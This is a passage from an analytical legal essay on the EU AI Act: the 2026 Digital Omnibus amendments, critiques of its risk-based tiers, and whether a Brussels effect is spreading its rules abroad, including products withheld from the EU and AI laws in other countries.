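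Harmonised standards do create that presumption. They are technical documents that turn a phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into procedures an engineer can follow. The European standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline for delivering them. In the recitals to the 2026 regulation, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that this delay, together with slow preparations in the member states, had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". This largely confirmed López-Tarruella's 2025 warning that the difficulty of interpreting the requirements could itself be expensive.

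The Commission was also late with guidelines. The Act required it to explain by 2 February 2026 which systems count as high-risk, but in July it had only a draft, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). A start-up that cannot tell whether its product is high-risk has to pay a lawyer or risk classifying it wrongly.

Sandboxes offer more individual help. A firm agrees a testing plan with the authority, receives guidance, and can use the authority's final report as evidence in its conformity assessment. If the firm follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaches of the Act during the tests, but the firm remains liable for any harm it causes. Spain set up a sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, before the EU adopted the Act. Each project takes up officials' time, so a sandbox can admit only a limited number of firms.

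Article 7 lets the Commission amend the high-risk list, but any use it adds must fall within an area already on the list, such as employment or education, and be at least as dangerous as the uses already there. The power would not have helped with general-purpose models, which needed a new chapter, and it does not extend to prohibitions. In *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, Palumbo (2025) objects that EU risk-based laws let the Commission make choices that belong to the legislature. For example, deciding whether to impose heavy duties on software that allocates school places is partly a technical matter, but it is also a judgment about fairness. This objection becomes stronger the more López-Tarruella relies on such powers to keep the law current.

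### The Digital Omnibus

The largest correction was a new law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was six days before most high-risk duties would have begun to apply.

| Subject | Act as adopted in 2024 | After the Omnibus |
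|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | Duties from 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Simpler quality management system | Microenterprises only | All small and medium-sized firms |
| Simplified technical documentation | Small and medium-sized firms | Also small mid-caps |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Firms must ensure a sufficient level | Firms must take measures to support it |
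| AI in machinery | High-risk duties apply directly | The Commission writes matching duties into machinery law |

Small mid-caps are firms that have outgrown the EU's definition of a medium-sized company but have fewer than 750 staff. The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox, with priority for all these firms. Even the smallest providers still need quality management rigorous enough to make their systems comply.

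The relief on quality management matters most, because it reduces the largest fixed cost in the Commission's study for the firms least able to bear it. It addresses much of the symmetry objection without exempting anyone from checking for bias. The savings will depend on what the authorities accept as a simpler quality management system.

Raposo (2026), whose criticism López-Tarruella had borrowed in 2023, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time. She is right that the requirements for a recruitment tool are almost the same as before, but her description is less accurate for a manufacturer of AI-controlled machinery.

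The Omnibus may put new firms at a disadvantage. It clarified a clause under which a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that one unit sold before the duties begin also covers later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged to private employers, while a start-up that launches a rival product in January 2028 has to comply in full. This exemption does nothing to protect applicants, and it is the kind of obstacle López-Tarruella worried about, although he wrote before the change.

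According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, and providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output as artificial. The new bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material also took effect on 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

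The Omnibus is also relevant to the argument that binding law becomes outdated. The EU took just over eight months to amend the Act and add two prohibitions. That is fast for EU legislation, but firms had spent much of that time preparing for a deadline that the legislature then moved. It seems that binding law can keep up, but with some loss of the legal certainty that is supposed to be its advantage.

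### Too little grading by risk, or too much

López-Tarruella largely accepts the risk tiers and asks who pays for them. Ebers also supports regulation by risk, but he thinks the Act often fails to follow that approach. He argues that the Commission had little evidence about actual harm when it drew up the high-risk list and relied heavily on public consultations. Simple, predictable software can face the same heavy duties as a system that learns from data. A tool that finds duplicate files may fall within a listed area, in which case its provider has to document why it is harmless, while the Act does not cover military AI.

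Ebers also criticises the Act for lacking a proper weighing of benefits against risks. In medicine, an opaque system may diagnose more accurately than one whose reasoning a doctor can follow. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer argue that the benefit outweighs the risk, but Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act does. He goes further than López-Tarruella, whose standard is to reach a fixed level of protection as cheaply as possible. Ebers would also ask whether that level is worth its cost in each case.

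Both looked to much the same instruments, chiefly guidelines, codes and the Commission's delegated powers. The Omnibus adopted some of what Ebers wanted. It provides a separate route for machinery, which he had used as an example of double regulation. AI that merely adds convenience to a product no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where other product laws already protect people well enough to replace parts of the Act. None of these changes gives the high-risk list a firmer basis in evidence. Vargas and De Gregorio see EU risk regulation in general relying more on constitutional values, such as fundamental rights and democracy, and less on scientific evidence.

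Other critics think the Act is wrong to grade by risk at all. Leufer and Hidvegi (2024), in *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, argue that the Act protects human rights less effectively because it moves away from the GDPR's rights-based approach. Ebers supports risk-based rules but shares part of this concern. Risk analysis works with averages across society, whereas rights belong to each person. For example, a recruitment tool might treat 99 percent of applicants fairly but consistently reject the few who have a particular disability. Its provider might judge the remaining risk acceptable, but those applicants still have a right not to be discriminated against.

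The AI Act leaves that right intact, because data protection and equality law still apply. The tiers determine who gets extra help in exercising that right, such as an explanation of the decision. An applicant rejected by a high-risk tool can ask for an explanation under the Act, but a customer treated unfairly by a lower-tier system cannot. López-Tarruella does not discuss this objection, although he counts fundamental rights among the aims that justify the law. If Leufer and Hidvegi are right, the Act already protects people too little, and making compliance cheaper for small firms would not help the customer.

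## Whether the rest of the world follows the Act

The costs of the AI Act would weigh less on European firms if their competitors abroad had to follow similar rules. EU institutions hoped for this from the start. López-Tarruella quotes a December 2023 press release in which the Council said the Act could set a global standard, as the GDPR had done.

They had in mind the Brussels effect, which Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described in a 2012 article. A jurisdiction with a large market spreads its rules through market forces, without negotiating. In the de facto form, global firms follow the strictest rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than several. In the de jure form, other legislatures copy the rules, which they may do because they share the EU's values or because global firms that already pay to comply want their local rivals to pay too.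 For example, a company that tests its recruitment software for bias to satisfy the EU might sell the same version in Brazil, then lobby Brazil's Congress to require the tests of everyone.

### Bradford's five conditions

In 2023 López-Tarruella thought a Brussels effect for AI was very likely. He found that the 2021 proposal met all five conditions Bradford had named for the effect.

The first condition is a large market. López-Tarruella argued that very few foreign firms could afford to leave the EU altogether, and that their earnings there would make up for high compliance costs. The second is capable regulators, and he pointed to the authorities that would supervise the market and impose fines. The authorities' weakness abroad matters less for this condition, because a firm that wants European customers has to fear losing them.

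The third condition is that the rules be strict. López-Tarruella linked the EU's strictness to the precautionary principle, which lets a legislature act before anyone can measure a risk, and to consumers rich enough to pay the resulting prices. He narrowed this point in 2025. Following the EU technology law scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu, he observed that the Act is strict only in its upper tiers, so a lower-tier system that complies with it may still break another country's law.

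The fourth condition is that firms cannot escape the rules by moving, as they can with labour law by moving a factory to another country. The AI Act meets this condition because it applies wherever the provider is based and European customers will not go abroad en masse to buy AI.

The fifth is that splitting the product by region must cost too much. Companies find it impractical to store Europeans' personal data separately, and López-Tarruella thought designing one AI system for the EU and another for everywhere else would be just as unattractive. This is true of only some duties. A developer tests a language model for dangerous abilities once, and the results are valid in every country. But a firm can easily show a notice only to European users, or switch off emotion recognition for European employers and keep selling it elsewhere. The Act forbids those employers to use it on staff in most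 cases.

López-Tarruella added a sixth factor, the Act's wide territorial reach, which leaves few global firms outside European rules. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* treats this reach as a separate Brussels effect, a legal extension of EU sovereignty. It is better to keep this legal effect apart from Bradford's de facto effect. A Canadian company that follows the Act when it selects staff for an employer in Lyon is obeying a law that covers it. The de facto effect begins when the company treats applicants for a job in Toronto the same way, which the Act does not require.

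### A likely effect, and one he did not want

López-Tarruella concluded in 2023 that global technology firms would have to adopt the European rules de facto. He called the de jure effect, in which other countries adopt similar laws, "more debatable and less desirable".

Supporters of the Brussels effect say that it spares European exporters from learning a new set of rules in each country. López-Tarruella doubted that other legislatures would adopt the same standards, and he warned that if they did, European firms might have to register their systems and appoint a representative in every country where they sold. South Korea's AI law now contains a rule of this kind, although it applies only to large foreign firms. He also pointed out that the EU writes these laws to regulate its own market, so any spread of European values is a by-product.

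His more fundamental objection was that this process is undemocratic. If a country adopts EU rules because its companies demand them, and not because it finds them suitable, the EU has in effect imposed its standards without seeking agreement. He thought this didn't fit the EU's foreign policy tradition. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) goes much further and speaks of "regulatory imperialism". ITIF is a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, and it includes the Center for Data Innovation, whose cost estimate López-Tarruella had quoted. ITIF wants poorer countries to write their own flexible rules, whereas he wants the EU to negotiate common ones.

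The objection seems aimed at the wrong form of the effect. A parliament that copies the AI Act after lobbying by local companies has still debated and voted on it, as parliaments do with most commercial law. López-Tarruella criticised the de facto effect less, though it is harder to defend on democratic grounds, because a user in Nairobi may get a product shaped by European rules that no Kenyan legislator voted on.

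### Four products that came late to Europe

By 2025 López-Tarruella was less sure that firms would comply at all. He named four AI products that American companies had withheld from the EU or released there late: OpenAI's video generator Sora, Apple Intelligence, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. In 2023 he had feared that compliance costs would raise prices for Europeans, but now he feared that they would not get the newest technology. He thought the companies could easily afford to comply but wanted to avoid the risk of very large fines.

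OpenAI released its video generator, Sora, on 9 December 2024. López-Tarruella wrote that it was available everywhere except the EU, but Broadcast's *GenAI video creator still unavailable in the UK* lists the United Kingdom and Switzerland among the excluded countries, and neither applies the AI Act. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the delay to regulatory compliance. Sora became available in the EU, the United Kingdom and Switzerland on 28 February 2025, less than three months after its first release, according to The Peninsula's *OpenAI launches Sora video generator in EU, Britain* (2025).

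Apple blamed a different law, the Digital Markets Act, when it announced in June 2024 that it would delay new AI features in Europe, according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024). Its behaviour was consistent with that explanation. The Commission had designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the Digital Markets Act, but not the Mac's, and Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac months before they could on an iPhone or iPad if they set it to US English, according to Thurrott's *Apple Intelligence to Launch in the EU in Spring 2025*. Apple brought the features to European iPhones and iPads on 31 March 2025, about five months after their American release (Apple, 2025).

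Google's case had more to do with data protection. Google delayed the EU launch of Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, until July 2023 because of questions from the Irish data protection authority, as Meyer reported in *Google brings Bard A.I. to Europe and Brazil* (2023). The Gemini phone app reached the EU and the UK on 5 June 2024 (Android Authority, *Better late than never*, 2024), two months before the AI Act entered into force.

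Meta's Llama is the one strong example. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It told Axios that the European regulatory environment was "unpredictable" (*Scoop*, 2024). It still planned to release them in the UK, which has similar data protection law (ITPro, *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*). Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with the same exclusion and cited uncertainty about the AI Act itself, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*. López-Tarruella lists Llama among the products withheld "until recently", but it is the only one of the four whose exclusion lasted.

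The exclusion is also odd. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, still online in August 2026, the licence shuts out companies and individuals based in the EU. A company based elsewhere may sell Europeans a product built on the same models, even if its developers work in an EU office. A start-up in Valencia therefore cannot build a product on Llama 4's multimodal models, but a competitor in Boston can build one and sell it in Valencia. European developers lose a free model while consumers lose little, which supports López-Tarruella's worry about competitiveness better than his worry about access.

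Fear of the AI Act's fines is unlikely to explain most of these decisions. No authority could impose a fine under the Act before August 2025, and three of the four products had arrived by then. Authorities could already impose fines under the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act. López-Tarruella conceded that the companies' complaints were not only about the AI Act, but he still used the examples to question how far its rules would spread.

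A later case has the same weakness. FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, but AI Is Everywhere* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that the medical AI company OpenEvidence withdrew from the EU and the UK over regulatory risk. The AI Act cannot explain the UK withdrawal.

### Continuity or change of mind?

López-Tarruella presents the 2025 article as further support for his earlier position, which he sums up as the view that the Brussels effect can happen but does not necessarily benefit the EU or its firms. The second half of that summary is accurate, since he doubted the benefits in 2023 and doubts them more in 2025. But he was also already sceptical in 2023 that other legislatures would adopt the same standards.

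López-Tarruella changed his mind about the de facto effect. In 2023 he wrote that very few companies could afford to abandon the European market. In 2025 he wrote that it was "becoming common" for companies to withhold products there, temporarily or for good. He uses this against Bradford's claim about market size, without mentioning that he had relied on the same claim. In *Algunas cuestiones de aplicabilidad territorial del Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689* (Gardeñes Santiago, 2025), Miguel Gardeñes Santiago, who coordinated the journal forum in which the article appeared, contrasts its caution with the triumphal tone of earlier writing on the Brussels effect.

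The withheld products also count against the fifth condition. López-Tarruella had argued that a second version of an AI system would be too expensive to design. Meta avoided that expense by writing a clause into a licence, which costs almost nothing. A firm that dislikes the EU's rules can offer its single version everywhere else, and the high cost of building a European version gives it a reason to stay out of the EU.

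Still, OpenAI, Apple and Google all came to the EU, as the market-size argument predicts, after delays of three to five months. These examples fit his 2023 view better than he suggests in his 2025 article.

Bradford remained optimistic. According to López-Tarruella, she argues in *Digital Empires* (2023) that a company that has paid to make a system reliable enough for Europe has no reason to build a less reliable one for other countries. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, quotes her view that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect", but notes that she wrote before the EU had settled the Act's final text and that her book never mentions ChatGPT or any other large language model.

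By contrast, Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher at the University of Turin, argued in an article that the Act will not trigger a Brussels effect. He finds the law ambiguous and expects the technology to outpace it. According to CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, he also speaks of a "patchwork effect" because the Act combines product-safety checks, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes in one statute, making it hard for other countries to copy.

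Almada and Radu worry more that the Act will spread to other countries than that it won't. The Act relies on the methods of product-safety law, which they consider too narrow to protect fundamental rights. Crum explains that, in their view, countries that adopt the Act will spread an approach that could undermine those rights. López-Tarruella cites their work for its point about strictness but does not discuss this argument, which is a more serious objection to exporting the Act than the inconvenience of registering in several countries. Almada later expected the Act to have less influence abroad, and in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* (Almada, 2025) he predicted that it would have only a limited reach as a global standard.

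The best evidence for a de facto effect comes from the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the leading Western developers signed the EU's code of practice, and the models they test under it are the same ones that Americans and Indians use. But several of these developers had published their own safety frameworks before the EU asked for any, so it is hard to tell how much the EU changed. For high-risk systems, nobody can judge the effect until at least December 2027, when the first duties begin.

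### AI laws outside the EU

López-Tarruella found in 2025 that all jurisdictions seemed to classify AI by risk, but that the technologically advanced ones preferred voluntary measures for particular sectors. He named Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, which he thought were waiting to see how the technology developed. In Latin America, he knew of binding bills only in Brazil and Colombia. He considered China a special case because its rules serve state control, though European law partly inspired them. He therefore concluded that the Act's de jure effect, meaning its influence on other countries' laws, was "for now, very limited".

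Several of these countries have since acted.

| Place | Law or bill | Risk tiers like the EU's? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Partly: extra duties for "high-impact" systems, no banned uses |
| Japan | AI promotion law of 2025 | No, and no penalties |
| Vietnam | AI law, in force since March 2026 | Yes |
| Peru | Law of 2023, detailed rules of 2025 | Yes |
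| Brazil | Bill that the Senate approved in December 2024 | Yes: excessive, high and lower risk |
| Canada | Bill that lapsed in January 2025 | Partly: "high-impact" systems only |
| Colorado | Act of 2024, which legislators postponed in 2025 | Partly: high-risk systems only |
| California | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No |
| New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No |

South Korea borrows the EU's vocabulary but places far lighter obligations on developers. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, developers of high-impact systems, which can include recruitment tools, file a risk review with a ministry and need no outside audit. Fines stop at 30 million won, about €21,000, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover.

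Colorado's 2024 law is the American law most similar to the EU's high-risk tier. It divides duties between developers and deployers and aims to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The governor signed it with reservations, and the legislature delayed its start from February to June 2026.

California and New York instead regulate developers of the most powerful models. The main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. These laws resemble the EU's chapter on systemic-risk models, not its tiers for uses such as exam marking or recruitment. Even so, direct copying is hard to show, because California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is ten times the EU's and matches a figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The revenue test also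 spares small developers most of the burden, which makes these laws "asymmetrical" in the sense López-Tarruella found lacking in the AI Act.

His verdict on the de jure effect holds up well, but part of the account supporting it is out of date. He described the most advanced countries as relying on voluntary measures while they waited to see how the technology developed, but South Korea, California and New York now have binding laws. He also overstated the agreement on classifying AI by risk, since neither California nor New York grades systems by how they are used. The countries that have followed the EU's tiers most closely, Vietnam and Peru, are not leading developers of AI. According to CEPA, Peru also lacks the oversight to make its rules effective.

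Crum explains this pattern better than Bradford or her critics do. He draws on experimentalist governance, a theory in which regulators facing the same uncertain problem try different solutions, watch one another and borrow selectively. On this view, a Korean category that looks European doesn't necessarily mean that the EU has set a standard. The EU might also one day learn from Korea's lighter reviews.

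### Treaties, trade deals and mutual recognition

In 2023, López-Tarruella proposed negotiating agreements with other countries. These would respect those countries' choices and could help with enforcement, since a state that had accepted common rules could supervise its own firms.

He suggested multilateral treaties first, although he admitted that governments agreed on little beyond non-binding principles from bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO. The EU could also put provisions on AI into its free-trade agreements, which already deal with digital trade. His most original proposal adapted a GDPR mechanism that lets the Commission declare another country's data protection adequate. The EU would accept a foreign authority or assessment body's approval of an AI system as sufficient for the European market. In return, the foreign country would bring its law up to EU standards and check systems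 before export.

The adopted Act allows limited recognition of foreign assessments. Article 39 lets foreign assessment bodies do the work of European ones if the EU has an agreement with their country, and under recital 127 the Commission should pursue such agreements. This could help a Korean maker of medical devices that contain AI, but it would do little for the provider of a Korean recruitment tool, which carries out the assessment itself and so has no outside certificate for the EU to recognise.

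The main test of the treaty route is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In 2023 López-Tarruella considered its draft the most important work in the field, partly because American representatives were helping to write it. By 2025 he was disappointed. He credited the convention with a common definition of AI systems and binding rules that go beyond earlier international texts, but found those rules minimal and vague. Worse, Article 3(1)(b) lets states exclude the private sector, which develops most AI.

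He slightly overstates this last point. A state may decline to apply the convention's principles to companies, but it must then address the risks they create through "other appropriate measures" and declare how it will do so. This duty is still weak because each state decides what is appropriate. The option made it easier for the United States to join, but it also lets a government largely keep the rules away from its technology companies. The consensus he had recommended therefore produced weaker rules than those the Brussels effect spreads without consent.

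The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. It enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, ratify it, which had not happened by the end of 2025. Switzerland plans to carry it out through limited changes to existing laws instead of copying the AI Act, according to CEPA.

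Norway, by contrast, is adopting the AI Act itself. It belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members agreed by treaty to adopt most single-market law. The most complete adoption of the Act outside the EU has therefore come through the kind of agreement López-Tarruella prefers, though Norway had accepted this arrangement three decades earlier.

López-Tarruella imagined trade agreements in which the EU asked its partners to move closer to European standards. Trade talks have so far been less promising. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* reports that US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that the proposed delay to the AI Act did not go far enough, and that he made relief from steel and aluminium tariffs depend on further changes to EU digital rules.
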